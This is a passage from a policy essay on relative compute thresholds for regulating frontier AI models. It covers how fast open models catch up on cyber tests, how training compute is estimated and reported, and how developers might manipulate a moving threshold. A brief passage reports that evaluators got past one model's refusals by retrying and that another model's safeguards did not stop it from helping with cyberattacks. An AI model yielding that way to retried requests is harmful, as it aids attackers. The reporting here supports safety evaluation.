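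Training a larger model most plausibly makes smaller ones less dangerous where attackers and defenders compete directly. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. With k = 10, exempt models have at most a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If defenders have the best models, their lead over attackers with exempt ones stays the same, however capable both become. When the danger depends on this lead, a relative threshold is enough to maintain it, and a fixed threshold would become stricter than necessary.

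Other dangers depend on what a model can do in absolute terms. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. Once a model is good enough to design the agent, a better model elsewhere does not make it safe. The same applies to a model that its developer cannot control, and a stronger model might not help there because it could be just as hard to control.

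According to Maldonado, the EU's code of practice limits systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The defender's lead helps a great deal against cyberattacks, and perhaps against manipulation, where automated detection could help. It helps much less against CBRN incidents and loss of control. A single relative threshold for all four would therefore be too loose for some of the most serious risks.

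Even in cybersecurity, a stronger model helps only if defenders can use it. The tools may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a person approving each step, and governments may have to pay companies to develop them. Defenders also have a much smaller lead over states or rich companies, which can train models close to the frontier, than over individuals. If extra performance stops making a practical difference, attackers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues think that large developers would still keep some advantage, because they could run many more copies of their models.

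### How quickly open models catch up

Defenders have the time between a new ability's first appearance and its general availability to prepare for it. The most direct recent measurement of this gap comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

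AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged over four levels of difficulty from problems for people with little security experience to ones for experts with ten years of it. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In the second, models had to attack simulated networks on their own. One was a corporate network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how open models compare with closed ones than of what either could do against a well-defended company.

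The open models were also cheaper. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

A 4-to-7-month lag is much shorter than the 17 months for which a record-setting model stays covered when k = 10. By the time a relative threshold exempts an old closed model, a model with similar cybersecurity ability has been available to download for most of a year. This weakens the objection in one respect, because a thief who stole B's files in month 18 would gain little that was not already public. Ending the duty to protect those files might therefore do little harm.

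For an open model, whether the threshold covers it at release matters far more than how long coverage lasts. Once the weights are released, nobody can withdraw them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or cut off those who misuse the model. An evaluation is therefore useful only if it happens before release.

Both fixed and relative compute thresholds can miss an open model such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Its training compute was well below both of the fixed thresholds in law. The largest known run at the time used about 130 times as much compute, so a relative threshold set at 1/100 of the largest run (k = 100) would also have missed it. As the largest run grows, a relative threshold would exempt open models trained with ever more compute, whereas a fixed threshold would still cover those above it.

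Some evidence suggests that the gap has widened again for the hardest tasks. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate did not predict whether open models would match those jumps. AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, measuring how far models could get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

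Both findings can be true, since the size of the lag depends on which abilities the test measures. In its post, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cybersecurity. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing. The lag in biology matters more for this question, because a stronger model helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Neither cyber test measured that lag.

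### The argument from limited attention

The remaining defence is that a regulator can examine only so many models and should start with those most likely to show something new. It does not claim that older models are safe. The argument is sound, and it gets stronger as the caseload under a fixed threshold grows. But it concerns the regulator's workload, and a regulator that relies on it accepts more risk in return for less work. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this trade-off in the case where cheaper chips bring more developers above a threshold. They note that regulators can raise the threshold to reduce the burden, but then accept a higher level of risk for society.

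Koessler and colleagues say that a regulator deciding how much risk is acceptable may reasonably weigh the cost of safety measures, the benefits of the technology, and the uncertainty about both. With a formula like M(t)/k, the legislature makes that decision once, when it chooses k. The level of ability it exempts then rises automatically each year, without anyone having to defend the new level. By contrast, an official who raises a fixed threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 has to publish the change and can expect questions about which models it exempts.

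### Combining a fixed threshold with a relative one

Combining the two kinds of threshold is the obvious fix, but the simplest combinations work less well than one might expect. Suppose the fixed threshold is 10^26 and k is 10. H again raises the relative threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

If the law uses the lower of the fixed and relative thresholds, it covers any run that passes either one. The threshold is 5 × 10^25 before H and 10^26 afterwards. Once the largest run passes 10^27, k times the fixed number, the relative threshold has no effect. The law then has an ordinary fixed threshold, and the number of covered models grows every year.

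If the law uses the higher of the fixed and relative thresholds, a run is covered only if it exceeds both. The threshold still rises when H is trained, from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, but by a factor of three instead of six. Here the fixed threshold has no effect once the largest run passes 10^27. It would matter again only if the reference fell, which can happen if the rule counts only runs from the past two years. It would then keep small developers exempt during a slowdown.

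The table compares these rules with three others, using the same invented runs and assuming that H arrives a little over a year after A.

| Rule | Threshold before H | Covered before H | Threshold after H | Covered after H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative only, k = 10 | 5 × 10^25 | A–D | 3 × 10^26 | H, A |
| Fixed only | 10^26 | A–C | 10^26 | H, A–C |
| Lower of the two | 5 × 10^25 | A–D | 10^26 | H, A–C |
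| Higher of the two | 10^26 | A–C | 3 × 10^26 | H, A |
| Relative, rising at most twofold a year | 5 × 10^25 | A–D | 10^26 | H, A–C |
| Relative, with lasting coverage | 5 × 10^25 | A–D | 3 × 10^26 for new runs | H, A–D |
| Two tiers | 10^26 light, 5 × 10^25 heavy | A–C light, A–D heavy | 10^26 light, 3 × 10^26 heavy | H, A–C light; H, A heavy |

A cap on the yearly rise lets the legislature choose how fast the threshold loosens. If the threshold can at most double each year, the effective compute of the largest exempt model grows sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. A cap also prevents one exceptional run from exempting several competitors' models on a single day. But the threshold falls further behind the frontier each year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold is a twenty-fifth of its size after one year and about a sixtieth after two. At the 4.1-fold growth that Kumar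 and Manning assume, the number of newly covered models would rise by four or five each year, about half as fast as under a fixed threshold. If the frontier grows by less than the cap allows, the rule works like an ordinary relative threshold.

Under lasting coverage, where the regulator tests each run only once, B, C and D keep their duties after H. But the twin that another developer trains eighteen months after B is still exempt, so B's developer bears costs that a competitor selling an identical product does not. A law could limit this unfairness by letting a developer end its duties with evidence about the model itself. Heim and Koessler favour a similar approach to precautions, letting a company drop them once tests show they were unnecessary.

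The two-tier system described earlier seems the most promising option, because the arguments for a rising threshold apply to some duties better than others. Full evaluations exist because nobody knows what a new model can do, so it makes sense to require them near the frontier. Protecting the model's files, reporting incidents and maintaining safeguards against misuse are useful because of what the model can do. A larger competitor doesn't change that, so these duties should apply to every model above the fixed threshold. After H, developers of B and C would no longer need a full evaluation for a new model of the same size, but they would still have to report incidents and keep the files secure.

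In the example, the relative threshold starts below the fixed one, so before run H, run D would have to undergo a full evaluation but would not have to report incidents. A drafter can avoid this by applying the light duties to every model in either tier, or by setting the fixed threshold much lower. With a fixed threshold of 10^25, the light duties would cover runs A to F before run H, and H as well afterwards.

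None of these rules catches a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, since they all count compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses a threshold for pausing AI development worldwide, suggests keeping compute as the trigger and using a broad set of capability evaluations to recalibrate the threshold over time. This would work for ordinary duties too. A regulator could test a few exempt models each year, starting with open-weight ones, which it can download without the developer's help. If one of them could do what had worried evaluators in a covered model, the regulator would have direct evidence that the threshold was too high. The law could then stop the threshold's automatic rise until officials had set a new one.

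## Finding out how large the largest run was

Applying M(t)/k requires knowing how much compute the largest training run used, and the developer often keeps that figure secret. A regulator would have to use outside estimates or require developers to report their training compute. "Frontier" here means the runs with the most training compute, which no longer always produce the most capable models.

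### How outsiders estimate a run

Most public figures for training compute come from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Estimation* explains how it calculates them. When a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI counts the operations directly. For a language model, the count is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

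If the developer has revealed only its hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's rated speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. OpenAI reported that an early image model, ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips, each rated at 125 trillion operations a second. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of the rated speed, which would put ImageGPT's training between 8.1 × 10^21 and 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

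When neither kind of information is available, the remaining method is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses it to estimate how much compute a model with undisclosed compute would have needed for its score. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which took 10^24.

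The benchmark method works badly for recent models. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Training methods also improve each year, so a curve based on older models overstates the compute of newer ones. Sometimes the only evidence is a passing remark. After Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs above 10^25 FLOP have no compute figure.

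The largest published estimate of training compute is still Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was also the largest in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists research up to November 2026 on chip sales, data centres and company spending, but no estimate for an individual closed run from that year.

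Data on infrastructure can show how large a training run could be. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A 90-day run using the whole site at 30 to 50 per cent of its rated speed would total 1.6 to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, three to five times the estimate for Grok 4.

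However, a company's computing capacity doesn't show how it divides its chips. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that one million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

The growth in computing capacity suggests that some 2026 training runs are larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Recent models are also more capable, but this is weaker evidence because developers have learned to build better models with smaller runs.

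### What an error does to the threshold

When a regulator sets the threshold from an estimate of the record, any error in the estimate carries over to the threshold. If the true record is three times the estimate, the threshold is a third of its intended value, and a nominal k of 10 works like a k of 30. That error is 0.48 orders of magnitude, nearly half the width of the band the rule was meant to cover.

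Epoch AI sorts its database entries into three confidence classes, each with a 90 per cent interval. The table shows how these intervals would affect a threshold with k = 10. The last column uses the earlier formula, N = ln(k)/s, and assumes the largest model accounts for 16 per cent of a year's training compute.

| Class | True value may differ from estimate by | k = 10 works like | New covered models a year |
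|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | – | 10 | 15 |
| Confident | 3× either way | 3.3 to 30 | 8 to 22 |
| Likely | 10× either way | 1 to 100 | Record-setting runs only, to 29 |
| Speculative | 31× either way | 0.3 to 310 | None, to 36 |

In the worst case for safety, the estimate is 31 times too high, so the threshold is three times the size of the largest actual run and the rule covers nobody.

A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cover six of the 25 models with compute estimates on the mid-2025 list. If Grok-3 had actually taken a third as much, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and would cover 19. If it had taken three times as much, the threshold would be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and would cover only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The other models' estimates are uncertain too, so nobody could say which six, or which 19, were above the threshold.

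Choosing the largest of several uncertain estimates adds an upward bias. Suppose five developers have each trained a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP, and an outsider's estimates have independent errors of the size in the "Likely" class. The highest estimate, which the regulator would take as the record, would typically be about five times the true value, or about twice with errors of the "Confident" size. The median of the five has no such bias, which is a further reason not to measure from the single largest run. Secret runs bias the estimate of the record downward, because the regulator cannot count a run it doesn't know about.

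The confidence classes are themselves rough. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. A 31-fold error either way would put GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper end is above the estimate for Grok 4. The mid-2025 list, however, puts the same GPT-4 estimate in the middle of its three classes.

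Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, are also hard to reconcile. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at a round $200 million and the cost of Grok 4 at about $500 million. If OpenAI and xAI paid the same price for compute, GPT-4.5 used about two-fifths as much compute as Grok 4, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Either number is a reasonable guess from outside, but if GPT-4.5 were the reference run, the choice between them would change the threshold by a factor of three.

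### Which computation belongs to the run

Even with full access to a developer's records, a regulator would need rules on which compute to count. The largest difference is between counting only the final training run and counting all the work that led to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A law that counted everything used to "develop" a model could therefore give a total up to ten times higher than one that counted only the final run, which is the full width of the band when k = 10.

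The stages after pre-training began to matter more in about September 2024, when developers learned to train reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, compute for reinforcement learning then grew about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as its base model used for pre-training. Outsiders who multiply parameters by training tokens leave out reinforcement learning, so they underestimate the total by more as that stage grows.

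Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took compute equal to about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget, which is unusually high. The EU counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, but President Biden's executive order did not, and Epoch AI's estimates do not. A European regulator that took its reference from Epoch AI would therefore leave synthetic data generation out of the leader's compute but include it in everyone else's.

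Distillation raises the question of whether to count the teacher model's compute as part of the student's. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer distils a model from one the size of Grok 4, and the student's own training also takes 3 per cent as much compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far below a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 5.15 × 10^26, which would make the small student model the new largest run. A drafter could avoid this by adding the teacher's compute when deciding whether the rule covers the student, but leaving it out when identifying the largest run.

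Epoch AI points out that existing rules also leave out reward models, which are separate models that score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training and running them can take a great deal of compute. OpenAI's researchers gave a reward model much of the credit when their system won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The total also depends on how operations are counted. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report half the total. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for numerical precision, although a chip can do many more operations a second with shorter numbers. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, was uncertain by a factor of four because the precision and chip settings were unknown. These problems are easy to solve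 if one authority writes the instructions and every developer follows them. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives such instructions, with separate methods for counting from the hardware and from the model's design.

The last gap is unreleased models, which are the hardest for outsiders to account for. Epoch AI assumes that the largest models are usually public, but that assumption is less safe if companies keep their strongest models for internal work. Even when a model is public, its training compute may be unknown. Epoch AI had a compute value for 44 of the 70 notable new models that developers published in 2023.

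### When the largest run is not the best model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. No earlier GPT had been smaller than its predecessor. Training compute had grown roughly a hundredfold with each generation, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

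Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the returns on reasoning training. In its rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training techniques could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind. Including experiments, OpenAI probably spent more on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, so the ranking of the two models depends on whether only the final run is counted.

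A threshold that follows the largest run can therefore miss the models that regulators most want to see. With Grok 4 as the reference and k = 10, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute, so many of the leading models of 2025 were close to the threshold or under it. A model that matched GPT-4.5 with a tenth of its compute would have used 6 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the estimate for GPT-4.5, and would fall under the threshold in either case. The rule would cover Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

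Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary. It argued that reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of any compute budget, after which developers could improve their models only by using more compute in total. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That is plausible, but no published figure is available to check it. If the prediction holds, a relative threshold will again pick out the strongest models, but a regulator could not confirm this from public data because it would need compute totals for the strongest models as well as the largest.

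### Who has to report training compute

The European Union has the most complete reporting duty in force. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they begin the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

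Developers must state the estimated compute in the notification to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how they arrived at it, including any approximations. This is far more precise than an outside estimate, but it is still a forecast, and the total can grow during training. The final figure should appear in the technical documentation, which covers the computational resources and energy used and which developers must keep up to date. They have to hand over this documentation only if the EU's AI Office asks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine.

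These duties apply only to models that are on the EU market or will be placed on it. A model used internally can count if it is essential to a service for customers or affects the rights of people in the EU, but not if the company uses it purely for research. A foreign developer can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, which had the largest training run on public record, came out in July 2025, so if xAI offered it in the EU straight away, the Commission may not yet have a reported compute figure for it.

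The three American state laws use training compute to decide who is covered, but they do not appear to require developers to report the figure. In California, the public report on a new model must include its release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. New York and Illinois require similar reports. A report published under these laws shows that the model passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much.

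The federal government briefly imposed a wider reporting duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training or planning to train models using more than 10^26 operations, and to report very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

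| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Compute figure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Estimated total and method, within two weeks | European Commission | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | Design, data, compute and energy use | AI Office, on request | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Basic report on a new model | The public | Apparently not |
| US executive order (revoked) | Training activities and large clusters | Commerce Department | Potentially |

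The United States would need to create a new reporting duty to use a relative threshold, whereas the EU could base one largely on information that developers already have to provide.

### The EU's answer to a missing reference

The European Commission has already written one relative compute rule, for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The rule works like M/k with k = 3, except that M is the training compute of the original model instead of the largest run. The Commission chose a relative measure because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed number would have treated the same change differently depending on the size of the original. The Commission acknowledges that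 few modifications now reach a third.

A company that modifies a model often cannot know how much compute was used to train the original. The original developer must give it documentation on matters such as intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but the European Commission's summary of that documentation does not include compute. If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models.

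Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it knows the original model's training compute, its threshold is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and it takes on no new duties. If it doesn't, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk, although its documentation need cover only the modification. The gap between the two thresholds grows with the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Grok-3, the higher threshold is 46 times the lower one.

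When a model's training compute is unknown, the Commission assumes the lowest value it is likely to have. Most models in the systemic-risk class have passed 10^25 FLOP, so a third of that is normally the strictest threshold the true figure would produce. The uncertainty therefore widens the rule's coverage, which is a sensible default for safety. A moving threshold could work the same way, measuring from the largest confirmed run until a developer confirmed a larger one.

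This default would be expensive for smaller developers, though. On the mid-2025 list, the largest finished model whose developer had published enough to count its training operations was Llama 3.1-405B. With k = 10, it would give a threshold of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 times lower than one based on Grok 4 and well below the current European threshold. The record holder would lose nothing by withholding its figures, because the rule covers it either way, and the companies that bore the cost could not make it disclose them. The one-third rule has the same problem, because the company modifying a model bears the cost when the original developer doesn't disclose its compute. A default like this is therefore useful for filling occasional gaps in a reporting system, but it is a poor replacement for one.

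### Publishing the threshold without the figure

A regulator could collect every large developer's total in confidence and publish only the threshold each quarter. Developers would then have the number they need to comply without seeing a competitor's figure. However, the law also has to state k, so anyone could multiply the threshold by k to find the size of the largest run. If the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and k is 10, the largest run is 5 × 10^26.

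Rounding the published threshold hides most of the information about the exact size of the largest run. If the threshold is a tenth of the record, and the regulator always rounds it down to a step of half an order of magnitude (10^25, 3.2 × 10^25, 10^26 and so on), a record of 5 × 10^26 gives a published threshold of 3.2 × 10^25. Readers learn only that the record is between 3.2 × 10^26 and 10^27. The effective k (the record divided by the published threshold) then varies between 10 and 32, and the number of newly covered models between about 15 and 22 a year. With an outside estimate in Epoch AI's best class, that number has a wider range, from 8 to 22, and the threshold can exempt models that the legislature meant to cover, which rounding down never does.

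Measuring from the second-largest run protects the leader's figure but reveals the runner-up's, and the leader is the company best placed to use that information. If the regulator used an average of several runs, each company could subtract its own total but would learn only the sum of the others. However, an average is sensitive to one huge run, as the hypothetical run H showed, so the regulator would be accepting a less stable threshold in exchange for secrecy.

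Changes in the threshold also reveal information about training runs. If it rises in April, everyone knows that one of the few companies capable of a record run finished one between January and March. This probably does limited harm, since developers tend to announce their models within months and the compute total reveals little about the data and methods that a competitor would most like to copy. Companies still treat the total as sensitive, so a statute would have to state who may see the reports and what happens if officials leak them.

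Secrecy makes the threshold harder to challenge. A developer whose run is 10 per cent above the threshold has good reason to ask whether the regulator identified the right reference run and counted its compute correctly, but cannot check. A law could let a court or an independent auditor inspect the underlying reports. It could also require the regulator to publish the exact figure after two years, when the largest run would be 16 to 25 times bigger than the reference run if growth continued at 4 to 5 times a year.

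Even without deliberate misreporting, the regulator would need some way to find honest mistakes. The easiest is to ask developers to calculate a run's total compute twice, once from the model's design and data and once from the chips and training time. For a run on rented chips, a third figure can be calculated from the cloud provider's bills. Public estimates are too imprecise to correct a developer's report, but a tenfold difference between the two would justify asking the developer questions.

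A confidential register also includes only the models that developers have to report. The Commission would have no figure for a Chinese or American model kept off the European market, so a worldwide reference would need information from other governments and a way to verify it. A reference limited to models on the EU market would avoid this problem, because the Commission could calculate it from the notifications it receives. From August 2027, these should include older models as well.

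## How developers can respond to a threshold that others move

Under a relative threshold, unlike a fixed one, a developer's duties depend on the largest training run as well as its own training compute, so one company's decision to train, release or report a model can change what the law requires of its competitors. No AI law has yet worked this way, so there is no record of how developers respond. But their incentives can be worked out from the formula, and banking and energy efficiency rules have long included standards that move with the leaders or the whole group.

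The examples below reuse the invented list, with k = 10. Run A took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, B 2.5 × 10^26, C 1.2 × 10^26, D 6 × 10^25 and E 4 × 10^25. A later run, H, took 3 × 10^27.

### The company with the largest run

The rule covers the developer of the largest run almost regardless of what it reports, because a run is always larger than a tenth of itself. Understating that run's compute therefore gains the developer nothing directly, but it can keep competitors covered. Suppose H's developer reports 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^27. The threshold stays at 5 × 10^25 instead of rising to 3 × 10^26, and the developers of B, C and D keep duties that would have ended. Reporting even less would not affect competitors further, because A would then set the threshold. The developer of the largest run can lower the threshold by at most the ratio of its run to the next largest, which is six for H and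 was two for A when A was the largest.

The leader can get the same result without a false report. If only released models can set the reference, it can keep H for internal use. It can also time the release. If the regulator updates the reference each quarter, releasing H on 2 April instead of 30 March leaves the threshold unchanged until 1 July. The three-day delay barely affects the leader but keeps competitors subject to the duties for three more months.

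Some leaders may want a higher threshold, because a low one may also cover their own smaller models. Suppose A's developer also trained D. If it overstates A's compute by 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 6.5 × 10^25 and no longer covers D. The developer may not need to report a false figure, because some questions about how to count compute are still open. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several, such as whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count compute spent on an experimental technique that yielded no improvement. A company could answer yes for A and no for D. Requiring it to use one method for all its models would remove most of this freedom, since a count that added 30 per cent to both runs would leave D covered.

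### Developers just behind

The developers of B and C gain when the record rises, so they have a reason to tell the regulator if they believe the leader has understated its run. This is useful because they know the technology and may have hired some of the leader's former employees, but they have an equal reason to exaggerate the size of the run.

Developers could also set a new record just to raise the threshold. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, freeing D would take a run of more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $420 million. Freeing C would cost about $840 million and freeing B about $1.75 billion. Whoever trained the record-setting model would have to meet the duties for it. Nobody would spend that much to avoid reports and evaluations, although developers would have more to gain if the rules put a ceiling on training. A company is more likely to raise the threshold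 with a huge run it wanted for other reasons. Letting only general-purpose models set the reference would exclude some of these runs.

### Developers near the threshold

D's developer plans a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. It could cut the run by a little over a sixth, as it could under a fixed threshold. Because the threshold is relative, it could also wait for the threshold to rise. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, D's developer would wait about six weeks, while a developer planning a run five times the threshold would wait a year.

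Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage in a fast-moving industry, so mainly those just above the threshold will do it. They can use the time to prepare data and run small experiments. If a competitor has just finished a run like H, they need to wait only until the next quarterly update. The harm is also limited, since the regulator misses only a model that would soon have been exempt anyway. A relative threshold mostly affects when developers who want to avoid duties train their models, whereas a fixed one gives them a reason to keep their models small for years.

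Developers have other ways to stay below either kind of threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that they can shift compute from training to inference, the work a model does when it answers a question, and get equal performance from a smaller training run. They might also split a run into parts or outsource some of it, and the article cites proposals to detect this by monitoring compute use below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators who expect such behaviour may have to audit laboratories' training practices, which would cost both sides considerably without a matching gain in safety.

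Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but they argue that corporate, labour and banking law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. A relative threshold needs the same tests, or one company could fill several places on the list through its affiliates.

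### How far one run can move the threshold

One unusually large run can exempt many models from a relative threshold. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 used about three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, the next largest model. Without Grok-3, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and covered 18 of the other 24 models with compute estimates. With Grok-3, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and covered five of them, so xAI's run would have exempted 13 models. The exact number is uncertain because the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, but the effect is large.

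The next table shows how much H raises the threshold under six possible references, first with H at its original size and then at ten times that size. The geometric mean of three runs is the cube root of their product, which gives less weight to a single large value than an ordinary average does. In the last row, the reference is the combined compute of all runs on the list, and the rule covers any run with more than a set share of that total.

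| Reference | H = 3 × 10^27 FLOP | H = 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 6× | 60× |
| Second-largest run | 2× | 2× |
| Median of the five largest | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| Average of the three largest | 4.3× | 35× |
| Geometric mean of the three largest | 2.9× | 6.3× |
| Total of all runs | 4× | 31× |

The second-largest run and the median are the only references that stop changing once the outlier is large enough. Both also limit how far a company can lower the threshold by hiding a run. If H's developer hides H, the second-largest reported run is B instead of A, and the threshold is half what it should be, compared with a sixth under the simplest rule.

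However, measuring from the second-largest run gives A's developer some influence too. If it understated A's compute, B could become the reference and the threshold would halve, and the rule would still cover A. If the developers of H and A both concealed their runs, C would be the reference and the threshold would fall by a factor of about four. Such coordination is harder to arrange than a single false report, and easier to discover. The median of the five largest runs is even harder to manipulate, but requires reliable figures for five runs instead of two.

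Audits can catch a developer that misreports its total compute, and some researchers have proposed building mechanisms into chips to verify claims about compute use. A regulator would audit developers just below the threshold, since they gain most by underreporting. Under a relative threshold it also has to audit the leader, whose report affects every other developer's duties. Audits don't help when a company moves the threshold by delaying a release or training an unusually large model, because its figures are accurate. They therefore work best when the threshold is tied to a reference that one company cannot move far.

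### Banks scored by their share of the total

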